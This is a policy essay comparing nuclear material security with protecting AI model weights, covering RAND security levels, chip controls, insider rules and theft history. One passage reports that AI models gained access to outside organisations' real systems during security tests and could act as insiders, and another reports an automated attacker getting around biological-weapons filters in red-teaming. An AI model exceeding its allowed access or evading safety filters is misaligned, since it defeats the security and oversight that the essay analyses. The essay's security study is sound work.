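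Nobody built the bomb, and all three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He also thought that even a stolen set of official blueprints would convey less than people imagined, because much of the skill comes from practice. And the experiment was about a country with factories and workshops, not a terrorist cell. But the laboratory's cost estimates show how much harder it was to make the material than to design the bomb. To make 50 kg of plutonium, or about six of the IAEA's significant quantities, the country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

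In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, did something similar for an arms control seminar taught by Harold Feiveson and Freeman Dyson, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*. He used only public sources, but the government classified the finished paper. Time reports that he got an A. A term paper is weaker evidence than a three-year project that weapons designers reviewed, but Phillips understood what it implied. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, quote him as saying that a workable design by an ordinary student would show the government that it needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

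The United States has kept trying to protect weapon designs. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to build a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the Department of Energy used the law to sue a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article on the hydrogen bomb pieced together from interviews and public sources. A judge temporarily barred publication. The government dropped the case within months, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. Such secrecy may slow a group down, but once one person publishes the information, it no longer works anywhere.

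The focus on material also had a practical reason. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, where outsiders are unlikely to notice. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, so monitoring has long focused on those steps.

In Bunn's 2006 model, halving the chance that a group can turn material into a bomb would lower the ten-year risk from 29% to 16%, and halving its chance of getting the material would lower the risk by the same amount. Governments preferred to work on the material because they could count it and put it behind a fence, whereas they had no good way to make physicists less able to build a bomb.

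AI may make this difference larger. Allison and Herzog warn that language models could supply some of the practical know-how that Frank thought blueprints left out. If that raised a group's chance of building a bomb from Bunn's 40% to 60%, the ten-year risk would rise from 29% to 41%. Halving the chance of getting material would then reduce the risk to 23%. That is a drop of 18 percentage points instead of 13, so guarding uranium becomes more valuable as expertise becomes easier to get.

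### Which part of AI corresponds to uranium

People who want to borrow from nuclear policy disagree about which part of AI corresponds to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat chips like enriched uranium and protect weights as governments protect weapon secrets. In *Safety is not Enough*, Argüello (2025), who chairs the Buenos Aires nuclear security foundation NPSGlobal, argues that the main danger in the nuclear field was always access to material, not knowledge. She compares weights to that material, calling them the "fissile core" of AI because they concentrate the results of an enormous amount of data and computing. She concedes that weights are easy to copy, which undermines the usual idea of custody, and she calls the nuclear comparison a warning rather than a template.

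Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest several nuclear counterparts in one appendix of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare making chips and then training a model on them to mining uranium and then enriching it, so the finished model corresponds to enriched uranium. In a footnote, they compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They also say that publishing a model's weights has no obvious nuclear counterpart.

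If weights are like uranium, guarding them well is most of what a government needs to do, but if they are like bomb designs, nuclear history suggests that secrecy will eventually fail and the government should look for something else to guard. American law might even treat some weights as a weapon design. Zhang and Henderson think that an open model from which users could retrieve restricted nuclear information might count as classified from the moment it is created.

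Both comparisons are partly right, because weights are expensive to produce, like uranium, and free to copy, like a design. No terrorist group could train a frontier model, and a developer that doesn't release its weights can limit where they are stored. But a theft leaves nothing missing, and the developer can't count the thief's copies, so ordinary accounting doesn't work. Sastry and colleagues similarly rate trained models high for having few producers, medium for how easily others can be kept out, and low for both ease of detection and ease of measurement.

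The table lists weights as required for only some attacks because a group may not need the best model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that anyone can download many models one generation behind the leading ones. A group might also get what it wants by getting around a closed model's safeguards through the developer's ordinary service. Guarding weights matters most for capabilities that only the newest models have and that their developers manage to keep hostile customers from using.

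The nuclear precedent is less discouraging for weights than the comparison with designs implies. The Livermore physicists worked out a design from books, which no amount of security at Los Alamos could have prevented. Three people can't work out a frontier model's weights from books, because they would also need a data centre. As long as training stays expensive, secrecy about weights has to withstand theft and leaks, but not independent discovery by a small group.

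However, a leak of weights would do more damage than a leak of a bomb design. Anyone with a design still had to find the uranium, whereas Sastry and colleagues think someone with moderate skill in machine learning could use published weights. They conclude that governments should put protections in place before dangerous weights become widely available, instead of waiting for a crisis as nuclear diplomats often did.

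Suppose five sites each hold some uranium, and each has a 2% chance of a theft in any year. The chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.98^25, or 40%. A thief who robs one site gets part of that site's stock, and the other four are still worth guarding. If each site instead holds a copy of the same model, the chance of a theft is still 40%, but one theft gives the thief the whole model, and guarding the other copies no longer keeps it from that thief. If the developer could manage with one copy at one site, the chance would fall to 10%.

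Algorithmic knowledge, the methods developers use to design and train models, is AI's closest equivalent to a bomb design. Researchers publish it, employees remember it when they change jobs, and others discover it independently. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Protecting this knowledge better might slow a rival company or state, but it would do little against a terrorist group with stolen weights, because the expensive work that requires the knowledge is already done.

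### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many people think AI and nuclear weapons are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair reason to study the comparison, but a government still has to know which policies would work.

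In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, two American specialists in defence technology, give three objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology, one of which is that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere. They add that AI is only one of several things that might help a country build terrible weapons. More physics PhDs would also help, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons. That parallel is limited, because a leaked model is available at once to everyone who downloads it, whereas a doctorate takes years and benefits one person at a time.

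Klyman and Piliero raise the related objection that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. A power station doesn't need bomb-grade uranium, but a model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but the nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it much further, as Iran's did.

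Because AI is general-purpose, some controls still burden legitimate users more than their nuclear equivalents do. Limits on chip sales affect hospitals and universities as well as smugglers, and a ban on publishing weights deprives everyone who would have used them honestly. Customers lose very little when a developer protects a closed model from thieves, because it can keep selling access. The developer pays for the security, and its staff may have to work more slowly. So this objection is much stronger against chip controls and publication bans than against guarding weights.

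Kahn and Horowitz also argue that the strategic value of AI is continuous, so a somewhat better model brings a somewhat bigger advantage, whereas even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. This seems right for competition between states, but a group planning one particular attack cares whether a model is good enough to help with it. Governments can also set a threshold on a continuous scale, as the IAEA did when it chose 25 kg of uranium-235. Keeping an AI threshold appropriate over time is harder. The 25 kg figure can stay the same for decades, but Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing AI thresholds at least once a year, because progress can make them too loose or too strict.

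The most important objection here is that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold uranium. Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. They accept that chips come closest. But smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of the chips people already have.

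Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips. They note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI, a position similar to that of Russia and the United States with HEU. They consider it nearly impossible to stop finished models from spreading. They also emphasise how many companies are involved. In 2023, firms built 51 notable models and governments built two.

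Both pairs of critics would put more effort into rules for behaviour. Kahn and Horowitz favour standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through hacking, and to a Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet warships from provoking each other. Such rules can work between governments that expect to deal with each other again. They offer much less against terrorist groups, which would not take part in standards bodies or sign such pledges, so they can't replace custody, which is meant to guard against those groups.

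### The case for guarding chips

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest answer to the claim that governments can't withhold anything, arguing that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

AI computing hardware is detectable, at least on a large scale. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. An estimated 140 or so data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show whether the chips in a building are training an AI model.

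Computing power is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it. Two users can't use the same computing power at once. If an owner discovers that a hacker is running programs on its chips, it can remove the hacker and regain all its capacity, but an owner whose weights have been stolen can't do anything comparable.

Computing power is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. The inspector can then use those figures to estimate whether a cluster could train a model of a given size.

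The supply chain is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre chip design. They compared this with the sensitive equipment on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate nuclear export rules, where each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) repeats these figures and concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. Strictly, the nuclear figures cover equipment that can help make fissile material, but the advantage for chips is still large.

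Kahn and Horowitz know these facts and mention the same companies. They disagree mainly about how long the concentration will last. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect progress in hardware and software to erode most controls on compute, until people can get many risky abilities from unregulated chips. If the number of chips needed to train a model with a given skill halved every year, for example, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take 625 in five years and about 40 in nine.

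The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Kahn and Horowitz say that export controls provide a window of time before competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute policy may affect when an ability spreads rather than whether it does. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise prefers making the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. Uranium has stayed out of terrorists' reach for some eighty years, far longer than anyone in this debate promises for chips.

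A more immediate limit on chip controls is that the four properties are strongest for the huge clusters that train models, and a thief doesn't need one to run stolen weights. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and they say that finding the computers involved would be extremely difficult. Chips also aren't radioactive, so port detectors that can find uranium would miss them. If smugglers diverted 1% of an order for 20,000 chips, they would have 200, which is far too few to train a frontier model but enough to run about five copies at three dozen chips each.

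How much that matters depends on the attack. A group that wants advice on growing a virus may need only one copy of the model and some time. A group that wants thousands of copies to break into computer networks at once would need thousands of chips, and would be much easier to notice.

Guarding the weights should come first against terrorist groups. They can't train a frontier model, so they can get one only if somebody steals, leaks or publishes it. Chip controls are a useful second barrier, mainly against attacks that need many copies of the model. Chip controls should come first against a pariah state with engineers, electricity and a government budget, which might train its own capable model if it could buy enough chips. Perfect security at American companies would not prevent that.

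## Securing the places where the material or the weights are kept

A developer that wants to keep its weights from terrorists has much the same job as the Russian institutes that held uranium in the 1990s. It must decide which attackers to prepare for, find out where all the copies are, keep them in fewer places, protect those places, test the protection and keep it working. American and Russian experts worked together on securing the Russian material for about twenty years.

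### Stating the threat

No site can be secured against every possible attacker, so nuclear regulators start by writing a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's security must be able to defeat. The public part of the American version for plants that hold bomb material describes well-trained attackers who are ready to die and may have help from an insider. The number of attackers and many details of their weapons are secret.

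Much of the cost depends on this description of the attackers. A good door may be enough against one burglar, but a site needs a standing guard force to stop a dozen trained gunmen. When the US Department of Energy rewrote its description in 2003 and again in 2004, its sites had to find money for more guards and barriers. Some other countries assumed much weaker attackers, so Bunn has argued that every site in the world should at least be able to defeat a modest group of well-armed outsiders, a well-placed insider, or both working together.

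*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave AI developers a comparable scale. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five grades by resources and skill. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed against the matching grade of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure that the level adds | Independent layers of security |
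|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Extra login checks beyond a password | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
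| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a fully isolated network, except those in production use | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. The table's rows for those levels are therefore a rough compromise.

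RAND does not say which security level a given model needs, and it describes its lists of security measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A government decides what threat the security around uranium must withstand, but that decision has mostly fallen to the developer in the case of weights, and the developer also pays for the security.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its own standard ASL-3. In its 2025 report on that standard, the company aims the security measures at attackers who don't work for a state. According to a security blogger's summary of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the standard now covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that can combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats,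 so a developer could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

### Finding the holdings and having fewer of them

Guards can only protect stocks that somebody knows about. In 1993 American diplomats in Kazakhstan learned that a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk had about 600 kg of HEU left over from a Soviet submarine fuel project. That was more than twenty times the IAEA's significant quantity. A diplomat who visited remembered a padlock on the warehouse door.

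The United States and Kazakhstan decided to move the uranium from Ust-Kamenogorsk instead of guarding it there. During Project Sapphire in autumn 1994, a team of about thirty Americans spent several weeks packing it, and military transport planes flew it to the United States for storage at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Kazakhstan received compensation worth roughly $25 million, or a little over $1 million per bomb's worth of uranium. The move ended the need to protect this uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk, where a fence would have had to work every night for decades.

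From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied other countries with small research reactors, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU) and some of which stood on university campuses. Engineers have since converted many of them to low-enriched fuel, and the original suppliers have taken back much of the HEU. More than thirty countries have given up all their HEU.

Clearing a site could still involve a lot of bargaining. In 2002 a joint operation removed about 48 kg of HEU from the Vinča institute near Belgrade. The institute's managers also wanted help with leaking used fuel. The American agencies lacked the authority to pay for that, so a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, provided $5 million.

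An AI developer also has to start by listing where its weights are kept. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the service offered to the public, and computers on which another organisation runs the model. Each can hold several copies. RAND advises moving all of them onto a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, which it considers necessary for many other protections. A forgotten copy on a research server is comparable to the uranium in the Kazakh warehouse, though deleting it costs far less than flying the uranium out.

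Commercial growth, by contrast, puts weights at more sites. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says protection is getting harder partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security is uneven. Suppose five sites each have an independent 2% chance of a theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then 9.6%. To keep that total the same after expanding to twenty sites, the developer must cut the chance at each site to about 0.5%, a quarter of the original figure.

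Each person with access to the weights also adds to the risk. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical.

### Protecting what remains

The American program distinguished quick fixes from full upgrades at Russian sites. Quick fixes included bricking up windows, hanging stronger doors, locking containers and stopping anyone from entering a storeroom alone. Full upgrades took much longer and added alarms, cameras, a control room and instruments to measure the material. The quick fixes gave a lot of protection for the money, especially against an employee acting alone. They were less effective against an armed group, because a strong door with no alarm only delays the theft.

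The guards have to arrive before the thief finishes, and they can't set off until something alerts them. Suppose a thief needs 2 minutes to pass the fence, 3 to get into the building, 6 to open the vault and 2 to leave, or 13 in all. The guards arrive 8 minutes after the first alarm. If the alarm sounds when the thief reaches the fence, they arrive with 5 minutes to spare. If it sounds when the thief reaches the building, the thief still needs 11 minutes, so they have 3 to spare. If it sounds only once the vault is open, the thief needs just 2 more minutes and the guards arrive 6 minutes too late. Doubling the time it takes to open the vault wouldn't help then, because all the extra delay would come before the alarm.

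Alarms also fail, so it helps to have more than one that goes off early enough for the guards to respond. If the fence alarm works 90% of the time and the building alarm 80%, and they fail independently, at least one works 98% of the time. When the guards need 8 minutes to respond, either alarm gives them enough warning. When they need 12, only the fence alarm does, so the chance of a timely warning falls to 90% even though the alarms haven't changed.

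The same arithmetic applies to a file of model weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage estimated that a model with a trillion parameters, or learned numbers, takes up a few terabytes. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to cross a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes more than 18 days. A security team that needs an hour to notice the transfer and cut it off would be too late in the first case and have plenty of time in the second. The speed limit delays a thief as a vault wall does, and like the wall it is of little use if nobody is watching.

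Anthropic already limits outgoing data. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea, and some thought it would either fail or seriously harm legitimate use. If a data centre sends customers 100 million answers a day of 5 kilobytes each, it sends out 500 gigabytes. A daily limit high enough to allow that would also let a two-terabyte file out in four days. Four days is a long time to spot a theft, but a limit on volume alone gives less protection than it seems to. Brundage would combine it with equipment at both ends of each cable to let through only approved kinds of requests and responses.

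Protecting against insiders requires different measures. Nuclear sites use a two-person rule, under which nobody handles the material alone, and Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights. Suppose one employee in a thousand would leak a model on principle. If 200 people can each reach the weights alone, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is willing to leak. Cutting the number to 20 lowers that chance to 2%. Keeping all 200 but requiring two to act together also lowers the chance of a leak to about 2%, since the group must then contain two willing people. The true figure should be lower still, because those two would also have to find each other. A developer whose 200 researchers all need access could therefore use a two-person rule to get much of the benefit of excluding most of them.

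Unlike uranium, a model may itself act as an insider. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained access to outside organisations' real systems during security tests. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans to watch its development work for concerning behaviour by insiders "both human and AI". This complicates the two-person rule, because if two employees let the same model handle their approvals, one fault in the model could produce both signatures. At least one approval should come from a person who has looked at the request.

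### How long the work took in Russia

The results in Russia were disappointing for a long time. In March 2005, Caitlin Talmadge found in *Striking a Balance* that after 13 years of work and more than a billion dollars, the United States and Russia had adequately secured less than half of the loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. At that pace, they would need another 13 years to secure the rest.

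Talmadge blames the slowdown of the late 1990s on officials who took control away from the scientists. She rejects the explanation that only the hard sites were left, because the scientists had worked at some of the most sensitive sites from the outset and progress slowed at easy and difficult sites alike. Early on, only about $10 million of Congress's $400 million was for material security, and a single exchange of positions between the governments could take months. Once the laboratories could deal with each other directly, the director of Los Alamos was within six weeks in Russia signing six contracts, and construction of a model security system began within two months of that. The bureaucracy in both capitals then grew along with the budget.

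Her best evidence is a comparison with the Russian navy. Scientists were still running the work on the navy's reactor fuel, and it continued to go well during the same years. General Russian obstruction is therefore a poor explanation, although the navy may also have been an unusually willing partner.

In February 2005 presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work. By the time of Bunn's 2010 report on nuclear security, the two countries had finished most of the planned upgrades, completing in about five years much of what Talmadge had expected to take until 2018. So the earlier slow progress was partly a result of how the governments had organised the program.

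Securing weights should be faster than securing fissile material, because a company can order its own staff to change a door or a password without waiting for a foreign ministry. Even so, RAND warns that some advanced measures could take years, and it generally recommends doing the basics well first. If a developer has to climb several security levels in a few years, RAND advises starting the slowest projects alongside the basic ones. Anthropic faced this choice in May 2026, when it postponed a deadline for research on isolated networks by more than four months to speed up many ordinary improvements. The case for quick fixes in Russia was similar, since bricking up a window in the first year improved security more than a plan for a control room did.

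RAND expects SL5, the highest security level, to require help from the national security community, so a government has to be involved at that level anyway. If Talmadge is right, officials should set the goal and provide the money, then let their security engineers deal directly with the developer's.

### Testing and upkeep

American nuclear regulators test sites by staging mock attacks, in which a trained team plays the adversary. The most embarrassing failure came in a real intrusion in July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the outer wall of the building at Oak Ridge that holds the country's main store of HEU. The complex, which had taken in the uranium from Kazakhstan, had some of the most expensive security in the world. But some of its cameras were out of order, and guards were so used to false alarms that they were slow to take the real one seriously.

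RAND asks for outside reviews from SL2 upwards. At SL3 it calls for an elite external team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4 the developer repeatedly tries to get its own weights out, both by hand and automatically. Software has an advantage here because a developer can rehearse a theft hundreds of times without putting anyone in danger.

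Automation may add to that advantage. Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people competing for rewards to get around its filters on biological weapons questions. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Weight protection is a different problem, so this result only hints at what automated testing could do there.

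The Russian program had upkeep problems that money for equipment couldn't solve. Bunn's reports describe guards who patrolled without ammunition and staff who propped open security doors for convenience. Congress wanted Russia to be able to maintain the systems alone by the start of 2013. Most of the cooperation ended in 2014, after which American experts could no longer check in person whether the alarms still worked. In *Beyond Crises*, Bunn treats the control of nuclear material as a permanent task.

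Weights need even more attention, because software changes constantly and any change can open a gap. Attackers are also likely to become stronger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two reasons: models are improving faster than defences, and weights become more tempting to steal as developers close off other ways of getting a model's abilities, such as distillation. The second reason doesn't apply to uranium, which doesn't become more attractive to steal when another store improves its security.

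Outside companies can weaken a developer's protection too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model. The intruders did not get the weights, but they could use the model, which might have been enough for a terrorist group.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, agreed that they hadn't fully reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier placed frontier developers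 at roughly that level.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the exact grade, which an outside assessor could set too harshly or too leniently. Much of SL3 concerns things an outsider can't easily see, such as how many employees can reach the weights and what the software lets them do. But the objection doesn't affect the main finding about states, because Anthropic's own August report says its security isn't meant to stop sophisticated state attackers. The report also says no frontier developer meets the standard of stopping them.

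So the disagreement is about whether these companies are slightly above or slightly below the line for SL3. The difference hardly matters for a theft by China's intelligence services, but it matters a great deal for one by a terrorist group or an angry employee, because RAND defined SL3 with them in mind.

Both companies are trying to improve their security by recruiting from the intelligence agencies, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. This fits RAND's advice that a security team at SL4 needs people who have dealt with such agencies before. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen says better protection would involve cutting systems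 off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access. All of these measures could slow the companies down.

### Guarding something in constant use

An owner can keep uranium in a vault for ten years without losing customers, but a commercial model earns money only while it is answering questions, so a working copy has to be connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. RAND treats this as one of the main constraints on isolating weights. Its SL5 measures isolate every copy except those in production use. For those, it recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only a narrow set of operations. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

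Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is the most detailed public account of work in that direction since then. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped its main research and engineering work under extreme security, chiefly to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had put less effort into physical protection to match. It also planned to soon isolate the systems that run finished models. The copies that answer questions may therefore be isolated first, although they seemed the harder case in 2024, while researchers keep working in more open environments.

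Hendrycks and colleagues see little point in trying to keep out the most capable states. Brundage sets out the case for that view at length before answering it. An attacker has to succeed only once. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and few companies can plan for an enemy with that budget. The leading developers were only months apart when he wrote, so a company that halved its research speed for security would soon fall behind. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreigners these companies depend on.

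His answer is to stop trying to keep most algorithmic ideas secret, since employees can carry them in their heads, and to concentrate on the weights, which nobody can memorise. Writing down a trillion numbers at one a second would take about 32,000 years. Almost nobody needs to handle the file itself, and even most of the developer's own researchers can work with the model through an interface. If that is right, a developer could restrict access to the weights without preventing its staff from using the model.

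Brundage takes encouragement from nuclear weapons, which governments have guarded closely while keeping them ready for use. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a missile crew practises constantly but almost never has to fire anything, whereas a model sends data out of the building all day in its answers. His other example, the secret cryptographic keys that the secure web depends on, is better. These keys are in regular use, and their owners have mostly managed to keep them locked inside special hardware. But a key is tiny and does one simple job, while a frontier model is spread over many chips and does thousands of different jobs.

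Confidential computing uses chips meant to protect data even while processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024, and when Brundage wrote, it still couldn't handle the largest models. He wants governments to help pay for its development and for shared designs that any company could use, since a developer that pays for this alone may lose ground to one that doesn't.

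Both sides accept that extreme security across a whole company would be ruinous, but they disagree about whether a developer can confine it to the weights. Measuring the lost productivity could partly settle this. If Anthropic's prototype showed a 5% loss, that would strongly support Brundage, while a 50% loss would support Hendrycks and colleagues, at least until the tools improved.

### The level needed against terrorists

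A developer that fears only terrorist groups needs SL3 under RAND's definitions. This makes the policy more feasible, because SL3 is within reach, unlike SL5. It also fits the nuclear precedent, since the American program never tried to make Russian storerooms safe from the Russian state.

Those definitions sort attackers by what they can do, however, and that has changed since 2024. Anthropic (2026) says in its September report on misuse of its models that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer resources. In one case, recounted by CyberScoop, two Chinese undergraduates used an automated system that produced more than a dozen potential zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) in a month. RAND had cited attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days as a reason for the four layers of security at SL4, which it designed against states. A dozen potential flaws is far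 fewer than a state has, but it took only two students to find them. A developer that only completes RAND's 2024 checklist for SL3 may therefore not stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Adding some SL4 measures now, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, would be sensible.

Brundage hopes to make stealing a model much more expensive than building an equivalent. This is a reasonable aim against a state, which can compare the two costs and choose. A terrorist group can't build an equivalent, so it may keep trying to steal one at any price it can afford, and the protection has to make those attempts fail.

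States matter to the terrorist problem as well, because a state that steals weights becomes another place that holds them. Suppose, using invented figures, that terrorists have a 1% chance each year of stealing a model directly and a rival state has a 20% chance. If one in ten copies stolen by the state later leaks to the public, the indirect route adds 2% a year, for a total of about 3%. Either stopping direct theft by terrorists altogether or halving the state's chance of success would reduce the total to 2%. SL3 could therefore be too low even for someone who worries only about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues can worry less about theft by a superpower only if the superpower keeps its copy safe.

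A group can also choose its target. Imagine five developers with equally dangerous models, four with a 1% yearly chance of a theft and one with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is 13.5%. If the four careful developers spend heavily to halve their own risk, that chance falls only to 11.8%. If the careless one instead cuts its risk to 1%, it falls to 4.9%.

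## Finding out that something is missing, and getting it back

Some thefts succeed despite the guards, and the harm they do depends partly on how soon the owner notices. An owner of uranium or plutonium can look for a loss by measuring the stock. This check is imprecise, and a similar check on a file wouldn't reveal that someone had copied it.

### Balancing the books

A plant that handles nuclear material takes stock at regular intervals, much as a shop does. It adds what has arrived since the last count, subtracts what it has shipped, and compares the result with what it finds on the premises. Accountants call the difference "material unaccounted for":

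material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it finds only 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, but plutonium also sticks to the inside of pipes and leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly off. If the plant's measurements of the 800 kg it received are typically off by 1%, its books will often be off by 8 kg even when nobody has stolen anything. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so measurement error can hide the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

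Inspectors therefore judge the gap against the measurement error. If 8 kg is the standard deviation of that error, and they want a false alarm in no more than one count in twenty, they have to ignore any gap below about 13 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm only about a quarter of the time. The inspectors could be 95% sure of catching a theft at this plant only if it was about 26 kg or more.

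Counting more often helps. With twelve counts a year, each covers about 67 kg and has an error of 0.67 kg, so the theft of 8 kg in one month would be obvious, though a gradual theft might not be. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel, leaving an error of only 2.3 kg for the year. But a badly calibrated scale errs in the same direction every month, which brings the yearly error back to 8 kg. Fuel rods and sealed containers are much easier to account for, because an inspector can count them and check the seals.

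Even careful owners have large gaps in their records. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts for the first fifty years, which showed 2.8 tonnes missing, or 350 significant quantities. It attributed the gap mainly to poor early measurements, waste and material stuck in equipment. Soviet plants had a further problem because some managers kept unrecorded reserves to help them meet quotas in bad months. A plant with such a reserve can lose material without its books showing a gap.

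### What thieves have taken

*Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn, 2010) reports more than 18 documented thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Most of the large ones happened within three years of the Soviet collapse.

| Year | Place of theft or seizure | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium at 90% | Police caught the thief by chance |
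| 1993 | Andreeva Bay naval base, Russia | 1.8 kg of uranium at 36% | The authorities arrested two sailors |
| 1993 | Sevmorput shipyard, Russia | 4.5 kg of uranium at about 20% | A guard found a door open |
| 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | 3 kg of uranium at 90% | Police arrested men trying to sell it |
| 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | 0.36 kg of plutonium | German agents posed as buyers |
| 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | 2.7 kg of uranium at 88% | Police acted on a tip |
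| 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 0.08 kg of uranium at 89% | Georgian agents posed as buyers |

The uranium in the table contains a total of about 8 kg of uranium-235, a third of a significant quantity. Most known seizures since the mid-1990s have involved grams.

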